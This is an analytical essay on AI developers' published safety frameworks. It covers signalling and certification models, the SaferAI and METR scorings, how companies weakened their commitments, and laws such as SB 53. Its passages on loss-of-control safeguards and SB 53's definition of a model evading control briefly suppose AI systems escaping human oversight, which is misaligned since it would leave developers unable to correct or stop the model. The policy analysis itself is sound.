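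Grossman turns to warranties in such cases. Buyers cannot judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so they will distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm that its models cause. This might work for ordinary failures, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the company could pay, so accepting liability would reveal little about the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

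An audience has limited attention, even when it can check every fact. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that ran twenty evaluations and put three in its launch announcement would probably choose them the same way. The audience should then assume that the other seventeen results were no better than the worst of the three.

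Buyers in Grossman's model also all agree about which products are better. But some customers of AI companies would pay more for a cautious developer, while others would rather have a model that refuses less. Developers that appeal mainly to the second group may keep quiet about strong safeguards as well as weak ones.

### What an imperfect rater adds

A rater can get around some of these obstacles by checking claims on the audience's behalf. Suppose the audience believes that 40% of developers are committed in the pool where every developer publishes a framework. A rater passes 80% of committed developers and 30% of uncommitted ones, so out of 100 developers it passes 32 of the 40 committed and 18 of the 60 uncommitted. A pass therefore raises the audience's belief that a developer is committed from 40% to 64% (32 of 50), and a fail lowers it to 16% (8 of 50).

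The value of a pass depends heavily on how many uncommitted developers get one:

| Committed developers that pass | Uncommitted developers that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 69% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |

Never failing a committed developer adds only five points to the belief that a developer that passes is committed, while cutting wrongful passes from 30% to 10% adds twenty. The easy test in the last row barely changes the belief about the many developers that pass, but it still hurts the few that fail.

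A second rater with the same pass rates can add a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. Two passes raise the belief to about 83%, and one pass with one fail leaves it at 34%, a little below its level before any rating. A second rater adds much less if it reads the same documents, reaches the same verdict four times out of five, and judges independently only the fifth time. Its pass then lifts the belief only from 64% to 66%, because a company that fooled one rater with a well-written document has probably fooled the other too.

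Even the single rater gives a committed developer a better expected reputation than an uncommitted one. If full trust is worth 10 to a developer, as in the earlier examples, a committed developer can expect a reputation worth 5.4 and an uncommitted one 3.0, whereas without the rater each had 4. An uncommitted developer would therefore gain 2.4 by adopting a committed developer's practices, and would do so only if they cost less than that. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds a similar effect in a market where sellers choose their own quality. A certifier gives sellers a reason to raise quality, but not to the level they would choose if buyers could observe it directly.

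### Certifiers with interests of their own

The models so far assume that the rater cares only about accuracy. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) instead models a monopoly certifier that maximizes profit. In a range of settings, the certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

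Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a certifier passes everyone who pays. Buyers expect a certified firm to have the average quality of 50 and assume that a firm without a certificate is worth nothing. Every firm would then pay up to 50 for the certificate, even though buyers learn nothing new from it. A safety certificate could work the same way if customers or regulators came to expect one and nobody checked how hard it was to get. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation of quality.

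But competition creates a different problem when the firms being rated decide which results to show. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers of financial assets who collect several ratings and publish the best one. The raters are honest, but they disagree more about complicated assets, so issuers gain more from shopping and the published ratings are biased upwards. Investors who ignore this selection pay too much. Severe AI risks are probably at least as hard to grade as complicated securities, so honest raters could easily disagree about them too.

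Suppose a developer can approach three independent raters with the pass rates above and publish a single pass. A committed developer will get at least one pass 99% of the time and an uncommitted one 66% of the time. An audience that sees a published pass should then put the probability that the developer is committed at only 50%, but an audience unaware that the developer could choose among raters would put it at 64%. If all three raters published their results whatever the outcome, three passes would raise the probability to 93%.

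A rater may have reason to publish less detail when developers can decline to be rated, because detail may put off those with mediocre results. In the earlier example, publishing costs 20 and developers scoring below 40 stay out. If the rater instead gave a single grade to every score from 30 to 50, and exact scores above that, developers scoring between 30 and 40 would join. They would get credit for the grade's average score of 40, leaving 20 after the cost, compared with 15 for staying silent. The audience would know a little less about developers in the middle but more about developers as a whole.

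*Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels that fit this pattern. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives exact figures. In Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values*, a profit-maximising certifier produces only partial disclosure, and a regulator that wants transparency prefers a less precise test because more sellers then get certified and publish the result. A rater that grades developers without asking them can publish every score without losing participants, so none of this applies to it.

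### Labels with an unknown standard

Audiences often know that a firm has met a standard without knowing how demanding the standard is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) study this problem in *Label Confusion* using ecolabels, which certify that a product is good for the environment. A consumer who sees a label must judge the product and the standard together, since either a good product or an easy standard could explain the label.

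In the main example in Harbaugh and colleagues' paper, product quality and the difficulty of the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale that can be written as 0 to 100. If consumers know the standard, a labelled product has an expected quality of 75 on average. If they do not, its expected quality is 67, because the label also lowers their estimate of the standard from 50 to 33. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club with standards low enough to admit him. The effect is strongest for firms with bad reputations, so such a firm may gain little from proving that it has improved.

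More labels make matters worse if consumers cannot rank them, because consumers can then infer from any label only that the firm met the easiest standard. With four such labels, the expected quality of a labelled product in the example falls to 58. As the number of labels grows, consumers eventually learn nothing from a label, but firms with good reputations may still feel forced to get one to avoid looking like the worst.

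If there is only one label, consumers can infer how hard it is to earn from the share of firms that display it. Suppose 90% do. Given the same even spread of quality, consumers should conclude that the standard is around 10 and that a labelled product is worth 55 on average. Wide adoption therefore makes the label look easy to earn. This inference requires consumers to already know how quality is distributed. If most firms had improved to qualify, the label could be both common and demanding.

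Publishing a safety framework is much like carrying a label with an unknown standard, because each developer sets its own thresholds, if it sets any. An observer who knows only that twelve companies have published frameworks cannot tell whether the companies are careful or publishing is easy. In the model, disreputable firms want the same label as reputable firms, which would rather avoid a label that disreputable firms have adopted. A careful developer could therefore lose standing when a careless one publishes a document that it also calls a safety framework.

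Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making one standard focal, so that everyone expects a firm to meet it if it can. Consumers then infer that a firm showing some other label could not meet the focal standard. This helps even if nobody knows exactly how hard that standard is, and a government can get much the same result by requiring firms to disclose whether they meet it. Ranked labels, such as the gold and silver certificates for green buildings, are another remedy. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) adds consumers who can work to find out what a label requires. An expert rater could do this once for everyone, so that customers and journalists would not each have to read twelve frameworks.

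### When the best developers stop signalling

Outside information can also make a signal less attractive to the people it is meant to favour. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling. In their example, a job applicant can mention good school grades at an interview, and the interviewer will also hear from a former boss. Workers of low, medium and high ability are worth 400, 700 and 900. The boss always recommends the high type, never the low type, and the medium type half the time.

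Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium workers mention their grades. A medium worker who mentions them gets 700. One who says nothing is equally likely to be taken for high or low and gets 650 on average, so medium workers mention their grades. A high worker expects a good reference, so she gets 900 by saying nothing but only 700 by mentioning her grades. Low workers also say nothing, provided that being caught lying would cost them at least 300. The interviewer can therefore tell high workers from low ones only by the reference.

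The reference need not be perfect. If the boss misjudged high and low workers a quarter of the time, high workers would still expect 712.5 from staying silent. Feltovich and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment on the game, with and without the extra information. People played both versions almost identically at first, but high types came to countersignal often with the extra information and almost never without it.

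For AI developers, the reference could be a record of publishing safety research or a good outside rater's verdict. A developer that expected a strong verdict might see little need for a detailed framework, and might even worry that publishing one would make it look like a middling company trying to prove itself. There is no clear sign of this in the publication record, since the early publishers have kept revising their frameworks. But if a trusted company did drop a promise, people without the extra information could not tell whether it was confident or backing out.

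Raters can also discourage disclosure in a simpler way. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, better outside information can leave the audience worse off. Someone with good news expects the outside source to bring the audience closer to the truth anyway, so they have less reason to disclose. A rater that partly replaces what developers publish therefore adds less information than its accuracy suggests.

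### Which features of a rater should matter

In these models, the usefulness of an AI rating depends most on how often a careless company can pass. Observers learn little about any developer from a rating that nearly every developer passes, however respected the rater is. A rater should therefore publish its criteria and show that it sometimes gives poor grades to prominent companies. A spread of grades is not sufficient evidence of accuracy, since a rater could produce one by grading how well the safety frameworks are written.

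Where a rater gets its evidence matters nearly as much. A rater that works from published documents can grade every developer without permission, so developers cannot choose a lenient rater or hide a bad result. But several such raters will miss the same things, so their agreement should count for much less than agreement among the same number of independent raters. Raters can get different evidence by testing models or inspecting a company's procedures, but developers can refuse access. If a rater announces whom it asked and who declined, the audience can assume the worst about those who declined, much as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box.

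The rater also needs to be free to publish failing grades, and its income should not depend on the companies it grades. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier can earn its fee without lying, because it can set a standard that almost everyone meets. Government or charity funding removes the incentive to set such a low standard, although these funders may have aims of their own.

Companies will also learn what a rater checks. If uncommitted developers raised their pass rate from 30% to 60%, a pass would justify only a 47% belief that a developer is committed. That loss of information may be worth accepting if they passed by adopting better safeguards. If they merely learned to write what the rater looks for, the rating would become less informative without making anyone safer. Supervised tests make it harder to pass this way.

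Finally, a rating describes a company on the day of the assessment. If a committed developer has a 25% chance of losing its commitment, as in the earlier example, the probability that a company that passed is committed falls from 64% to 48% by the time it has to decide whether to pause. A rater that returned shortly before the decision could catch some of those changes, if the company still let it in.

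## What the published frameworks commit developers to

Observers could learn more by reading the frameworks than by counting them. In the signalling models, committed developers distinguish themselves from uncommitted ones by making a promise that the uncommitted ones would lose too much by copying. A framework can serve this purpose only if it contains such a promise, worded firmly enough for outsiders to tell whether the developer kept it.

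### The three frameworks of May 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman, who publishes a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, went through the Seoul commitments paragraph by paragraph in May 2024 and noted which companies already complied. He wrote from memory, using public information, and asked for corrections, so his notes are only a rough guide. He credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with any action on thresholds, safeguards and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Meta had tested its models for some cyber and weapons capabilities, but he considered the tests inadequate.

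Anthropic's framework largely defined which test results would count as reaching its next threshold, while OpenAI's and Google's described their thresholds only in general terms. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards it had listed were not ready before a model reached the threshold. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk by unspecified means and to pause as a last resort, and Google promised to make a plan. A careful reader could therefore have ranked the three companies by how firmly they promised to pause.

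However, publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it. OpenAI had promised to publish a scorecard of its models' risk levels. When it released GPT-4o that month, it said it had evaluated the model under its framework and found the risk to be medium or lower, but it published neither the scorecard nor the evaluations.

Stein-Perlman thought that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. He summarised the discussion as "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google have safety plans and other companies don't", and added that people might not notice if a company wrote a meaningless framework. This was one observer's impression, but it matches the pooling example, in which the audience checks only that a document exists.

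### A shared outline

In August 2024 METR described the elements that the three early frameworks had in common. It checked all twelve frameworks against its list of nine elements in March 2025 and again in December. Of the 108 possible matches, it found 84 in March and 89 in December, so most of the convergence had happened by the time the later companies first published.

Some of the small rise since March may have come from METR reading the same text more generously the second time. Three of the five gains belong to Cohere and Nvidia, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, found only one labelled version of either company's framework.

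By December, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft each contained all nine elements. Amazon's had eight and Cohere's four. But the tally records only whether a framework addresses an element. The accountability element, for instance, covers intentions to set up oversight, so a company that hopes to consult outsiders can get the same tick as one that has promised an annual audit.

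### How SaferAI scored the contents

SaferAI's study of the same twelve frameworks, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, measures how complete and specific they are. SaferAI adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them by importance, and scored every framework on each one. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. SaferAI published its reasoning for each score, so readers can check it.

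Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table lists the scores beside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Developer | Common elements present (of 9) | Score for content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
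| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The six frameworks with a full set of elements score from 18% to 34%. An observer using the checklist would rate these six companies equally, although Anthropic's framework scores almost twice as high as Microsoft's.

SaferAI meant its criteria to be ambitious, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices, so the low scores do not show that the companies aren't trying. The researchers therefore also combined the highest scores that any company received on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median. A company could reach it by adopting the best provisions that its peers had already published.

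The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and models how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures whether a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who checks the decisions and what the company tells the public.

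| Group of criteria | Lowest and highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the typical company's framework and the best provisions in any framework is largest in governance. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, and OpenAI and Naver give their boards a clear role. Most companies have none of these, although banks and airlines have long used similar arrangements. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%. No company states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds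 of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. SaferAI suggests that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, in which case a low score is weaker evidence of a lack of commitment.

None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that it has not already listed. The median score for safeguards against loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, is 6%. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Without that promise, companies can engage in the kind of ratings shopping described earlier.

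On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42, for example, got 90% on outside audits because it promised one every year. Smaller developers may have good practices that the leaders could copy, but SaferAI also notes that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company that does not expect to build a dangerous model gives up almost nothing by promising to withhold one.

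### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, not model reports or internal practice, so its scores will be too low for a company with careful procedures but a short document and too high for one that writes well but does little. The study gives the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's properties and testing). The scores also do not show whether a process would work or whether a threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model.

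Scoring also takes judgement, and raters assess different things. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models. Stein-Perlman's scorecard, which covers conduct as well as documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which it ranked third. It disclosed this and published its reasoning, so readers can check the score, but it is less independent when grading a client's document.

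The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Discretionary wording

SaferAI gave lower marks to discretionary language such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments such as "we will", which accounts for much of the difference between its results and METR's on pausing. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. SaferAI looked for a clear policy of pausing development until safeguards are good enough, and scored eight companies at 25% or less and none above 50%.

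Of the four companies that scored 50%, OpenAI came close to a firm promise by committing to halt development at its Critical threshold, but it did not commit to withdrawing models it had already released. Meta would stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about models already in use.

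The frameworks treat safeguards similarly. Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may include" once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, and OpenAI describes "potential safeguards" without committing to them. No company sets a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around a model's restrictions. Several companies also reserve the final decision for their executives, and OpenAI's leaders can accept any remaining risk.

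Some clauses depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors have already created. If one company lowers its standards, these clauses can weaken the others' commitments without any change to the text.

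A company that says it "may" do something cannot break its word, so an uncommitted developer gives up almost nothing by writing such a sentence. A committed developer may still have good reasons to write one, since it cannot know in advance which safeguards will work, and a rigid promise might force it to apply a useless one. SaferAI distinguishes frameworks that help a company learn from those that let outsiders hold it to account, and thinks current frameworks are better suited to learning, which benefits from flexibility. Discretionary wording is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks commitment, but it also prevents a committed company from using the framework to prove its commitment.

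### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare

Even where companies set thresholds, it is hard to tell which is stricter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI approach cyber thresholds. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it has certain capabilities, such as automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because a model may have the skill before there is good evidence of the harm. Anthropic named cyber attacks as a concern in its 2025 policy without fixing a threshold, and dropped the category in version 3.0.

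Companies also tend to test models against internal benchmarks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all companies would share and measure the same way, with each company free to set stricter ones. They think this is already feasible for automated AI research, where a threshold based on the rate of progress would cover the wording used by all three companies. For cyber risk, they built a model of expected harm, but its key numbers are their own illustrative estimates. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to recommend a number.

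A common minimum would make it easier to tell whether a company fell below it, but might make it harder to see who goes well beyond it, unless outsiders could verify the stricter thresholds too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as varying substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and attributes the shortage of outside compliance checks partly to the lack of a standardised audit.

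### How the promises have changed

Companies can also loosen a framework by editing it. Two companies revised theirs while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost marks. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, all that remained of this commitment was a statement that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also weakened a promise to immediately notify law enforcement to a statement that it might do so. It removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, which, according to SaferAI, Grok 4 had already exceeded on cyber tests when xAI released it in July. Because xAI had labelled the February document a draft, it did not break a final commitment. But removing a threshold after a model has passed it can let a company keep the reputation for an if-then rule without having to act on it.

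Google DeepMind changed its framework less drastically between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and its list of what it would monitor after release with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The threshold for AI research had mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Zhu points out that Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

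Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of just over 300 significant changes to existing commitments, about three quarters weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This excludes 173 new commitments, most of them in Meta's 2026 revision, Anthropic's version 3.0, or earlier revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to just under half. These counts also give a dropped promise to pause the same weight as a reworded reporting duty. The trend is not uniform. Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1.

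Companies were also less open about loosening their promises than about tightening them. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, readers could fully identify only 36% of the significant changes from the company's own account. For another 34%, they could tell roughly which part of the framework had changed but not how. The account did not mention the remaining 30%. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

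Claude, an AI model made by one of the companies under study, did both the first round of coding for these figures and the repeat checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the texts. The repeat checks agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change clearly, so the evidence on direction is firmer than that on disclosure.

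Other reviewers have also noticed the loosening, including of the promise to pause, which would be the hardest to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel for the Future of Life Institute's July index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated that promise. The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks in 2026, but its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that some still lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority for decisions.

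### Partial separation or a low bar

SaferAI's scores range from 8% to 34%, which is consistent with partial pooling if committed developers tend to write stronger frameworks. The three companies that had published by May 2024 average 29%, and the nine that published later average 16%. But Google DeepMind, one of the early three, scores below G42 and Meta, both of which published around the Paris deadline. The early companies also employed people to study dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman observed that most of the Seoul signatories did not, so some of the gap may reflect expertise rather than commitment.

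Cohere's framework is at the bottom of the table with a score of 8%, yet METR counts it among the twelve, which suggests that a thin document is enough to join the group. Someone who only counts frameworks gives Cohere and Anthropic the same credit. Stein-Perlman's remark suggests that many people were doing this even when there were only three frameworks to read.

These two readings can both be true if only some of the audience reads the frameworks closely. Close readers can tell Anthropic's and OpenAI's from the rest. How much they learn about the companies' motives depends on how much a strong framework burdens the company that writes it, and the peer ceiling gives a rough test of that. Any company could score 54% by copying its rivals' best provisions, but none has come near that. Perhaps companies expect staff, customers or courts to hold them to what they write, in which case a higher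 score is some evidence of commitment. Or perhaps so few people reward a better framework that copying one isn't worth the effort.

The revisions fit the second explanation better. If companies had much to lose by dropping a promise, they would do it rarely and explain it carefully, but they have loosened many promises, often without identifying the change. The scores are probably weak evidence of which developers took their frameworks seriously when they wrote them, and weaker evidence of what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is somewhat informative, but the three-point gap between Meta and Microsoft is almost meaningless, since a single revision or a different choice of criteria could reverse their order.

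## Laws that require a framework

Until 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. California can now fine the largest developers for breaking such promises, New York will be able to from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most advanced models. These laws make breaking a promise more expensive. They also require both committed and uncommitted developers to publish frameworks, so readers learn less from the fact that a developer has published one.

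### What a legal duty does to the signal

In the earlier example of partial pooling, an observer could be 80% confident that a developer with a framework was committed. If a law makes every developer publish one, that confidence falls to 40%, the share of committed developers in the whole group. Publication then shows only that a company complies with the law, perhaps to avoid a fine. Publishing nothing also means something different, because the law probably does not cover a company that does so.

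California's law probably destroyed little information, because the large American developers were already pooling. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published frameworks before the governor signed it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but objects that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The dates of the early frameworks also remain on record, so an observer can still give Anthropic some credit for publishing in 2023.

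### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Foreign companies can qualify, but California would probably find it hard to investigate one with no staff or business there.

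SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

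SB 53 requires a covered company to review its framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, the company must publish the new version and a justification. This partly addresses the unannounced changes that Zhu found, although a general justification might satisfy the law without identifying each change. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played. It could not lawfully announce a risk rating without publishing the evaluations behind it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2024.

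Some of the most revealing information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual reports that the office must publish from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The state may therefore learn which developers are careful, but customers and journalists will not be able to tell from these reports.

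### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version adopts California's revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million, where the first version allowed $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

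New York's law could still become the stricter one because the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who and what SB 53 covers. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

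The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, to manage that risk. They can do so by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework must include estimates of when models might exceed the highest risk tiers and the criteria for accepting a risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. SB 53 requires neither the estimates nor the criteria. The AI Act's duties apply to models released since 2 August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

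| | Who must have a framework | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Requests for information, access to models, recalls |

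Signing the EU code is optional, so it could in principle be a signal. But the Commission presents the code as the clear route to compliance, and a company that does not sign has to prove its compliance another way. A company might therefore sign to reduce its legal work. The AI Office receives signatories' unredacted frameworks, so it can compare developers more closely than the public can.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A developer that expects the state laws to be blocked has less reason to fear their penalties.

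### The fine for breaking one's own framework

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Suppose a committed developer would break a specific promise 5% of the time and an uncommitted one 60% of the time. If every breach led to the maximum fine of $1 million, their expected fines would be $50,000 and $600,000. The same promise would cost the uncommitted developer twelve times as much, and signalling depends on this kind of difference. But every company that must comply takes in more than $500 million a year, so $600,000 is less than 0.12% of its revenue, and even the maximum fine is less than one day's sales.

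The separation condition requires a promise to cost uncommitted developers more than it is worth to them, and committed developers less. If a promise would win a company $20 million in contracts, the fine would have to be at least $33 million to deter uncommitted developers from making it, while committed developers would keep making it until the fine reached $400 million. Even the $30 million that New York's first version allowed for repeat violations would have been slightly too low, since the expected cost to an uncommitted developer would have been $18 million. A $1 million fine can separate the two types only when the promise is worth between $50,000 and $600,000, which is very little to companies of this size.

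The real expected fines could be lower or higher. If the attorney general discovered and proved only one breach in four, they would fall to $12,500 and $150,000. SB 53 makes discovery more likely by barring developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report violations. It does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court might fine a company separately for each model it released without a promised test. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety policy could also hurt the company more through lost trust than the fine would, since outsiders rarely get such solid evidence.

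However, a company that expects to breach its framework can revise it first. If such revisions let an uncommitted developer avoid five out of six of its breaches, its expected fine would fall from $600,000 to $100,000, only twice that of a committed developer. The fine would then fall mostly on companies that neglected to revise their frameworks in time.

### Why vague promises are safer

The penalty also gives companies a reason to write less specific frameworks. A developer can be fined for releasing a model without outside testing if it wrote that outsiders "will" test every model, but not if it wrote "may". Even a committed developer has a reason to write "may", because writing "will" would mean budgeting for legal fees and an occasional accidental breach in return for extra trust from the few people who read frameworks closely.

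SB 53 limits this only slightly. A framework has to address all ten topics, and a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company need only describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it can set weak thresholds as long as it describes them accurately. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) therefore argues that transparency alone is insufficient. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

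It is hard to tell how much vagueness the law has caused. SaferAI found a lot of discretionary wording in frameworks that predate SB 53, and xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened theirs by September 2025, although the bill was already before the legislature by then. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but attributes the change to competition. The law does give companies an incentive to be vague, but they clearly had other reasons too.

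### Anthropic's two documents

SB 53 does not require a company to use the framework it already had, and Anthropic keeps its existing framework separate. It calls version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework" and deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", partly, it says, to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which are far worse than the 50 deaths or injuries in SB 53's definition.

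The separation has some advantages for an observer. No law compels Anthropic to publish the voluntary policy, so its existence could still be informative. Anthropic can also use it to set ambitious goals that it might miss. The policy describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public goals that are "not hard commitments". A company that put everything into one legal document would probably leave such goals out.

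But readers now have two documents and may not know which promises the company can be fined for breaking. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy counts as a framework under SB 53, which defines one broadly as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The law also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

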